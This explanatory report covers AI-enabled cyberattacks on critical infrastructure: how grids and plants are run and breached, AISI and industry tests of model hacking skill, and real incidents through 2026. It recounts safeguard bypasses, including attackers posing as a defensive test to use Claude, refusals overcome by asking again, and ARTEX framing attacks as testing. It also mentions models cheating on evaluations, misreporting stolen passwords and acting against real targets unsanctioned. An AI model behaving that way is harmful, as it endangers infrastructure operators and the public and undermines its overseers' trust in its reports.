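# Protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled cyberattacks: costs, priorities, and the dispute over rogue AI and human misuse

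## What is critical digital infrastructure, and how is it attacked?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger lives or the economy, such as power, water, finance, health care and telecommunications. Computers run almost all of it, and someone who gains control of those computers can cut off electricity or halt a payment system without going near the site. Attackers have done damage this way since at least 2010. AI systems can now do much of the work these attacks require, so people disagree about how much protection to buy, for whom, and whether to guard against people who misuse AI or AI systems that act outside human control. The answers depend a good deal on how engineers built the infrastructure and what attackers have managed without AI.

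The United States counts 16 critical sectors, including dams, chemicals and financial services. According to *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, private companies own and operate most of this infrastructure and have to cooperate with the government only under some regulations, contracts and emergency powers. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with officials and industry, found that operators, the companies or public bodies that run the infrastructure, differ enormously in money and staff, both between and within sectors.

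The other sectors run on electricity, so a failure in the grid can spread to them. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example in its 2023 guide to industrial security. A grid company loses the radio link to some of its equipment, and a large generator goes offline because nobody can monitor it. A substation then loses power, and the imbalance triggers further failures across the grid. The blackout then reaches refineries, pipelines and water treatment works.

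### Inside an electricity company

Every operator has information technology (IT), the office computers that handle email, billing and records. Many also have operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. A bank relies almost entirely on IT. A waterworks needs both, but it can keep supplying water for a while when its billing system is down.

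At a regional electricity company, head office staff send invoices and answer email on an ordinary network. In the control room, dispatchers use a supervisory system called SCADA, which collects readings from substations and sends commands back. Substations are usually unstaffed. Each has a small controller that receives the commands and operates the breakers, the heavy switches that connect or cut a line. When a dispatcher clicks to open a breaker, the command travels over a cable or mobile data link to the controller, which trips the breaker, and a sensor returns the new state to the dispatcher's screen. Protective relays in the substation also detect faults and can cut a line without a command from the control room.

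OT once ran on specialised hardware that was isolated from other systems. Cheap standard networking has replaced much of that hardware, partly because companies wanted plant data in the office and engineers wanted to do maintenance remotely. NIST notes that this has left OT far less isolated from the outside world.

The usual remedy is segmentation, which means dividing a network so that breaking into one part does not give access to the rest. NIST recommends a buffer zone that stops traffic from passing directly between office and control networks, separate passwords on the two sides, and in some cases gateways that let data through in one direction only. Polish grid companies apply the same idea to wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, these companies typically require the control link to a farm's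 substation to pass through a simple serial connection, to make it harder for an intruder at the farm to reach their own networks.

### Why known flaws stay open

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that turns the flaw into access or damage. Software makers respond with a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. A flaw that the maker has not yet had time to fix is called a zero-day. A patch protects operators only once they install it, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes.

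Office computers often install patches automatically. In OT, according to NIST, the vendor and the operator both have to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, because a faulty one could stop a process or endanger people. Sometimes the system then has to be revalidated. Rebooting, a standard fix for office computers, may be unacceptable in OT. Installing a patch may also mean halting equipment that runs around the clock, so the operator has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead.

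The age of OT equipment makes this worse. NIST estimates that office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes more than 20. By then the maker may have stopped issuing patches. Old controllers may also lack the memory to run security software, and an operator that adds another company's product without the vendor's approval can lose the vendor's support. That leaves hardening around the device, which means making changes in advance that make a break-in harder or limit the damage, such as installing a firewall to filter traffic before it reaches a controller that nobody can patch.

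Many vulnerabilities can be fixed without a patch. At the Polish wind and solar farms, CERT Polska found controllers and other equipment still using their default passwords.

### The stages of an attack

An attack on infrastructure generally involves finding a target, getting into its network, moving through it and causing an effect. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs one of the best-documented examples, an attack on a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people.

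Attackers often find targets by searching the internet for equipment that accepts remote logins. In this case, they got in through a wind farm that had no direct relationship to the heating plant. The farm's remote-access gateway was exposed to the internet and required only a password to log in. It remains uncertain how the attackers got administrator rights on the gateway, because they wiped it afterwards. Some gateways of this kind had gone unpatched for long periods. Operators in the industry also commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several farms.

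The attackers moved from the wind farm into a private mobile data network that the grid company used to communicate with remote sites. The network allowed any connected device to contact any other, although the industry treated such networks as safe. One of the devices, a controller at the heating plant, still had its factory password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that took this route, and it found that the same configuration is common in Poland.

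The attackers spent 11 days looking around. Then, early on 29 December, they halted the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system, locked staff out with new passwords, and reset network equipment to slow the repair. That day's activity lasted under five hours. Staff began restoring the controllers from backups while the attackers were still inside, and the outage was short enough that no customer lost heat or power. Nobody at the plant suspected sabotage. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, the operator blamed a contractor and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew what else had happened in Poland that day.

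Breaking into a network and erasing files takes fairly general skills, but stopping a particular turbine requires finding out which controller runs it and what input it accepts. The attackers spent most of their time at the plant on this preparation.

### What earlier attacks achieved

The table gives the scale of the best-known cases.

| Attack | Effect | Duration | Cost, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
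| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges damaged; no public service lost | Months | – |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | More than 230,000 homes without power | One to six hours | – |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity demand cut off | About an hour | – |
| NotPetya, worldwide, June 2017 | Thousands of computers lost at shipping, drug and logistics companies, among others | Days to weeks | Over $10 billion |
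| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | Pipeline carrying about 45% of East Coast fuel shut | About five days | $4.4 million ransom, roughly half recovered; wider losses not included |
| Poland, December 2025 | Grid companies lost contact with at least 30 wind and solar farms; one turbine stopped | Brief outage at the plant | – |

Stuxnet was a program that changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the control screens showed normal readings. It used several zero-days and reached machines with no internet connection, probably by portable drive. Press reporting attributes it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially confirmed a role. The operation required detailed knowledge of that one plant, and the damage stayed there even though copies spread elsewhere.

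In Ukraine in 2015, attackers prepared for months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies, then opened breakers remotely. TechRider's *Celebra grupare de hackeri Sandworm, asociată GRU, ar fi atacat cibernetic infrastructura* gives the number of homes that lost power. Engineers restored supply within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, attackers targeted a single transmission substation near Kyiv with a program that could send breaker commands by itself, and engineers again restored power quickly by hand. Both attacks succeeded technically but achieved rather little, largely because the equipment could be operated manually.

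The NotPetya malware did far more damage, though it didn't operate any circuit breakers. Its makers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread through company networks around the world and made files unrecoverable. The shipping line Maersk had to rebuild thousands of servers and estimated its loss at $250 million to $300 million. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, but this is a rough estimate. Microsoft had published a patch for the main flaw three months earlier, but NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to many patched ones.

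A criminal group got into Colonial Pipeline's network through an old remote-access account protected only by a password, and encrypted office computers. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Filling stations across the south-eastern United States ran dry, partly because of panic buying. An attack that never reaches OT can still stop a physical service if the operator cannot bill for what it delivers or cannot be sure how far the intruders have got.

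The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 came during a spell of snow and hard frost. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked the controllers that link each substation to the grid company, which could then no longer supervise or control the sites remotely. The farms went on generating. At a larger heating plant, one with nearly half a million customers, intruders had been active for much of 2025, stealing passwords and taking an interest in the industrial systems. Their attempt to erase the plant's computers failed because security software detected and blocked it. (A manufacturer attacked the same day received a different erasing program, which CERT Polska thinks a language model largely wrote.)

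Accounts differ on how close Poland came to disaster. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says 500,000 people could have lost electricity, and a senior Polish minister said the country came very close to a blackout. CERT Polska gives a similar number, but for the larger plant's heat customers, and reports that even losing the output of all 30 farms together would not have destabilised the grid. CERT Polska's technical account deserves more weight on the farms, but it does not settle how a successful attack on the large plant would have affected people's heating in that weather.

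### Access held in reserve

In May 2023 Microsoft publicly described a Chinese state-backed group that it calls Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that the group had broken into IT networks of American communications, energy, transport and water operators, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The group mostly used stolen accounts and the administrative tools already on the machines, which makes its activity hard to distinguish from that of ordinary staff.

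The targets had little value for spying. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to move from IT into OT and disrupt services in a crisis or a war with the United States. China denies involvement. Nobody has publicly tied an outage to this access, so the table above omits Volt Typhoon. A record of past damage can therefore understate what a state could do.

### Who attacks

States are the most skilled and patient attackers, and their aims are spying, sabotage and preparation for war. They also have the most to lose from retaliation, which may explain why they leave so much of their access unused. They don't always hold back, however. In July 2026 the UK and EU member states attributed the December attack on Poland to Centre 16 of Russia's FSB security service, and the UK announced sanctions on 24 people and entities over Russian cyber and influence operations. Those sanctions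 are a mild penalty compared with a military response. Attribution also takes time and can stay contested. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed, with moderate confidence, to a different group from the one CERT Polska identified.

Criminals want money. Many are expert at breaking into office networks, but few have had a reason to learn how a particular turbine works, because they can demand a ransom just by encrypting files. They fear arrest and, perhaps more, the attention of a major government. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the group responsible said it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and within days it said it was closing down.

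Activists want publicity and generally attack whatever poorly protected equipment they can find. Those sheltered by a friendly government have little reason to fear punishment. Militarnyi's *Russian Hackers Attack Hydroelectric Power Plant in Poland* describes how pro-Russian activists twice got into the same small hydroelectric plant in 2025, pushed its settings to their minimum or maximum until the generator stopped, and published a recording.

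In practice the groups overlap. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* describes intelligence services, criminals, activists and private companies working as parts of one Russian system. The UK government says Russian agencies have given criminals intelligence tasks and worked with a company to recruit hackers from universities. A state that works through others can deny responsibility, so the fear of retaliation deters it less.

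## What can AI systems do in a cyberattack?

In simulations, AI agents can now do most of the work of breaking into an office network, from finding flaws to taking over an administrator's account. Agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. There is less evidence about the last stage of an attack, in which the attacker makes a pump or turbine do something harmful, and much of that evidence comes from companies that sell security.

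The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested these skills since 2023. AISI either gives a model a single puzzle or places it in a cyber range, a simulated network of computers. In the range, the model works until it reaches the goal or runs out of tokens, which are short chunks of text. AI companies charge by the token, so the number of tokens used gives a rough measure of cost.

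### Finding a target and a way in

Few tests cover the choice of a target. AISI's early ranges start after the attacker has got into the network, so they don't test whether an agent could find a vulnerable water company on the internet or trick an employee into giving away a password. The evidence that models can work out what a network contains is better. The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, built a mock factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices. It gave frontier models, the most capable available, only the network's blocks of addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models mapped the network and matched the equipment to known weaknesses.

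An attacker then has to find a vulnerability and turn it into an exploit. AISI tests this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. It grades the challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. On apprentice tasks, which suit someone with one to three years in the field, models' success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

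OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Mythos Preview within weeks. Digital Today reported that it scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out what a program does without its source code, in just over ten minutes. AISI thought the task could take a human expert about 12 hours.

These puzzles contain weaknesses that the model is meant to find, but real software may have none that it can find. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, therefore also uses a suite of real databases, phones and routers, described in its *FrontierCyber*. In that suite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Some were in widely used software, including a database system. Irregular's *Assessing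 GPT-6 Astra* adds that each success cost substantially less than with the earlier model, assuming the same price per token. Many infrastructure operators use the same software, so a single new flaw can expose many of them at once.

### Moving through a network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI designed a chain of 32 steps that leads to the data, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes these steps as grouped into nine milestones. They include stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and reverse-engineering a program. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It gives each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and using all of them costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic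 model released in February 2026.

The table gives AISI's results on three of its ranges. Zero Energy is a harder company network, and Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system.

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
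| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The newer Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is better evidence for AISI's finding that it is stronger. Even a 30% success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, a failed attempt may alert the operator. The Last Ones has no defenders, and AISI doesn't penalise a model for actions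 that would set off an alarm. AISI has also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a raw score may overstate a model's skill.

Zero Energy addresses some of these objections. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research, and security software on its machines. AISI told the models to obtain the administrator's credentials for the research zone. Nobody had planted a route to them, and AISI gave no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models ran experiments to test their ideas and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

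A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These sums cover only the model's tokens. An attacker would also have to pay to get in and stay hidden.

The result has several weaknesses. A fault in the simulated router let the models reach internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they still had no passwords, but the test provides little evidence of whether they could get in from outside. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. The network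 also lacked the cloud services, staff clicking on things and old equipment that most real companies have. AISI gave the models no internet access, which was sensible because agents in one of its other cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

No one watched the network or responded to the intrusion, either. Fifteen hours of experiments would give a competent security team plenty of time to notice. Many infrastructure operators have no such team, though, and the intruders at the Polish heating plant went unnoticed for 11 days. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security the NCSC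 commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI tested the models working alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. A human could steer the models away from dead ends and supply information they lack, which would probably make them more effective than these results suggest.

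### Reaching the physical equipment

Cooling Tower is AISI's test of this stage. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. A few weeks later, the newer version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. So an agent can carry an attack from an office network to industrial controls without human help, at least in a small simulation with no defenders.

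Booz Allen tested models on real controllers, and they met all eight objectives it set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model changed the wrong version of a control-room display, detected that this had no effect, and found a different way to take over the operators' screens. It also found that one supervisory gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. In the final test, the models found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

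Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models, one controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. But the models often found ways around these defences. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer might, and many of the weaknesses they exploited were similar to those investigators found in Poland. The laboratory's rules required a person to approve each physical action. The models met every objective, which shows that they have the ability but not how reliably they would succeed at an unfamiliar plant. Moving a robotic arm also falls far short of damaging a turbine or cutting off a city's water.

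Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats knowledge of the particular plant as the main obstacle for attackers, since they can already reach many controllers. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, expects this obstacle to shrink. Industrial firms ask public AI models about problems with their operational technology, and Kaspersky thinks this knowledge will accumulate in the models and eventually help attackers. Whether that happens depends on what the AI companies do with the data.

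In October 2026 Frenos published a study of how well AI models plan attacks on water and power controls. Frenos sells security to industrial operators, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. It ran 16,980 tests on ten models. Of these, 13,884 asked for a single decision, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan, and 576 were simulated runs. In the attack-plan tests, Frenos described the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal, and the model had to arrange the steps. Frenos then checked whether the plan would have reached the goal in a simulation.

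Only three of the ten models in the study reached the success rate of about 90% that news reports led with. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* breaks down the results. Three of the six frontier models produced workable plans in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts, and the other three in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. Frenos also tested four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The best foreign one reached 36.2%, ahead of half the frontier models, and the best American one reached 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects poor planning or a refusal to help. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* links the gap between commercial and open-weight models to their safeguards, but stronger safeguards ought to lower the commercial models'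 scores.

Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. An attacker could test the plans and discard the bad ones, but would need a good simulation of the plant. But even a failed attack may interrupt service, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, as Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) points out.

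Frenos acknowledged that its study doesn't show that AI can find a target or carry out an attack without human direction. It also gave the models much of the information that the intruders in Poland had spent days finding. The study is therefore stronger evidence that some models can put known facts about a plant in a workable order than that they can discover those facts. AI does seem to speed up preparation when people direct the work. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to recreate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says this took far less time than it otherwise would have, though Anthropic makes Claude and was a partner in the work.

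### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress by estimating the length of cyber task that the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the leading models' time horizons over time to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

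In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raised the implied annual growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

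Removing any single model from the data that predates Mythos Preview leaves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates that figures for general software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, which would explain why the two trends are so close. If AISI is right, developers can't easily improve a model's programming without also making it better at hacking.

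The tasks are too easy to measure the newest models properly. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. AISI uses this lower limit to compare models over time, but the results understate what the models can do.

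A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean a model can do more damage. The tasks test skills such as finding flaws in a program, in self-contained settings that nobody is defending. A model that completes 12 hours of such work might still fail at a much shorter job on an unfamiliar controller.

AISI has underestimated the pace of AI progress before. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but two did. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, capabilities exceeded AISI's forecasts in 2026 even though AISI repeatedly raised them during the year.

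### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI grades its models under its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the top level for cyber skill, above High. Under the 2025 version, a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as after release.

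In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. Irregular's discovery of new flaws in real products is relevant to the framework's first test, and Zero Energy to the second. According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI thinks the behaviour it saw in Zero Energy supports the Critical rating for both Astra models.

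The rating measures skill at breaking into computers. Nobody has shown Astra shutting down a power station, and neither set of tests included a live operator or plant equipment. The public versions of Astra have safeguards against cyberattacks, which AISI switched off for its tests. A determined attacker might get round them. In 2025 AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, although between model generations the time its staff needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours.

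### When anyone can download the same skills

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. It can do neither once it publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with a copy can remove much of the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Defenders can therefore prepare in the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's skill. Anthropic tried to use this time through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work.

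That period is getting shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 trailed the best closed models by six to ten months. For two Chinese models AISI tested in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the gap was four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on single tasks. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than single tasks.

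The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Opus model. Safeguards barely limited the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again.

Adding four to seven months to GPT-6 Astra's release date gives a range of January to April 2027. Haigh assumed a lag of four to six months and said only that open models with comparable cyber skills were likely to appear during 2027. Both estimates assume that open-weight developers can repeat the unusually large advances of 2026, and AISI says it can't predict that from its measurements. A preliminary assessment by AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed American models in July.

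## What part has AI played in real attacks?

AI has carried out much of the work in several break-ins since 2025, nearly all of them into office networks, cloud accounts and websites. The most widespread physical damage of 2026 was to food in supermarket freezers. The attackers exploited default passwords and outdated equipment, and nobody has published evidence that they used AI. In the table below, no attack with a documented role for AI damaged physical equipment.

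Victims can rarely tell whether AI was involved, because an AI agent breaks in with much the same tools as a person. The best evidence comes from AI companies, which can read the requests attackers send to their models, and from servers that attackers left open to the internet, which investigators sometimes find. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers sends no requests to an AI company, so a lack of evidence for AI doesn't rule it out.

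In the table, "documented" means that someone who examined the attackers' tools or the victim's systems has reported the use of AI. "Suspected" means that an official has said AI was used but has not published evidence. The table leaves out break-ins that AI agents carried out during tests without anyone ordering them to.

| Evidence for AI | Attack | Target | Effect | Attribution | Source of the AI claim |
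|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | About 30 companies and government agencies | A few break-ins | Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic |
| Documented | Intrusion, January 2026 | Mexican water utility | Control systems not breached | None public | Security researchers |
| Documented | PaperCut campaign, August 2026 | Users of a print management program | Hundreds of organisations attacked | None public | Google |
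| Documented | ConnectWise, October 2026 | Customers of an IT management company | At least 162 cloud environments breached | Storm-0940, aligned with China | FBI |
| Documented | South Korean banks, 2026 | Three banks | Data on about 67,000 people exposed | Chinese-speaking attacker | FBI |
| Documented | exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | French media, entertainment and education websites | Data stolen; number of victims undisclosed | Probably a Russian speaker | Google |
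| Documented, but the AI was the victim's own | Binance, October 2026 | Cryptocurrency exchange | $6.3 billion stolen | North Korea, which denies it | Binance |
| Documented for finding the flaws, not for attacks | PHP flaws, October 2026 | Websites worldwide | Hundreds of sites went offline; some attacks | None public | The researchers who found them |
| Suspected | Late November 2026 | UK Department for Work and Pensions | Online services down; payments continued | None public | Prime Minister Andy Burnham |
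| None reported | Summer 2026 | US water companies | Some control systems compromised | Hackers linked to Iran | – |
| None reported | Refrigeration, October 2026 | Hundreds of French supermarkets, some blood banks | Food spoiled, some fires | Iranian military unit, according to France; Iran denies it | – |
| None reported | Refrigeration, November 2026 | Shops in at least seven countries | Food spoiled | None official | – |

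### From spying to automatic exploits

Anthropic disclosed the first large case in November 2025. It calls the attackers GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored them. They convinced Anthropic's model Claude that it was working for a security firm on a defensive test, and used it against large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025). The attackers got into only a few of their targets. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

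The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of how much of the work Claude did, based on records that outsiders can't check. People did the rest, including choosing whom to attack.

In January 2026, an intruder using AI got into a Mexican water utility but did not breach its control systems. The case is therefore not evidence that AI has reached industrial controllers outside a simulation.

By mid-2026, criminals were giving AI longer stretches of work. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated a group that had broken into one organisation's cloud systems, probably for money. From those systems, the group used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and keys belonging to others. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours, and the agents handled errors as they arose. But Google said in September that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous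 attack system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

Two months later Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". Its evidence came from an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which connects to several AI models. When the maker of a popular web application announces a patch, exploit_agent compares the old code with the new, looks for the flaw that the patch fixes, writes an exploit and launches it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that the server held stolen data and Russian-language comments, one of which described the system as a pilot.

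According to Digi24, The Telegraph described this as the world's first fully automated cyberattack, but Google's evidence is narrower. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google did not say how many organisations the operator had attacked or tie the stolen data to a particular exploit the system had written. Google does seem to believe that the exploits worked. Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that this was the first example Google had identified of attackers automating every step from finding a flaw to getting into organisations.

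Even if she is right, the automation covered only the break-in. Someone had to set up the system, and the server held separate scripts for what the attacker would do once inside. Because exploit_agent worked from published patches, installing those patches promptly would have protected its targets. Website operators can often do that within a day, but if someone built a similar system for industrial equipment, an OT operator that has to schedule an outage weeks ahead could not patch that quickly.

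Vanderlee also described an August campaign against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software. The attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations.

### ARTEX and cheap attacks on many targets

In July 2026 an anonymous developer published ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's security. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to outside models. AI agents then scan a target, find weaknesses and exploit them with little human help. On 13 November the FBI warned that various groups had been using ARTEX since at least August to attack organizations in sectors including finance, energy, health care and telecommunications. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

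Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that the FBI examined. The Flash models were cheap and had no observable safeguards when the user presented the work as security testing. AISI had found that another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, was well behind the best closed models at moving through a simulated company network. Attackers evidently don't need the strongest models to get into poorly protected real networks.

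Some accounts exaggerate what the attackers achieved. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attack on ConnectWise, an IT management company, gave them access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. But Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that they attempted to log in to that many. The security company Huntress confirmed at least 162 break-ins, about 7% of that number, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). In another ARTEX campaign, a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and broke into at least nine.

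Both counts of successful break-ins are minimums, but most attempts seem to have failed. A failed attempt wastes little effort when software makes it, so failures would discourage such an attacker less than a team choosing and attacking each target by hand, unless they alert someone who can stop the campaign. Attackers can also avoid paying for AI. In several cases Mandiant handled in 2026, intruders ran AI models on victims' cloud accounts, and the charges reached $1 million in the most expensive case.

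The FBI also said that some ARTEX attacks went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that these were the fastest cases, not the average. It also reports that the South Korean institutions attacked with ARTEX lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. ARTEX also produces conspicuous network activity, so a company that monitors its network has a reasonable chance of noticing an attack, though perhaps not in time to stop it.

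South Korean criminals have used the same program, ARTEX. Police in South Korea arrested seven people over attacks that took about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations. Most of the attacks used ARTEX. The FBI thinks it allows people with minimal technical skill to run several complicated attacks at once.

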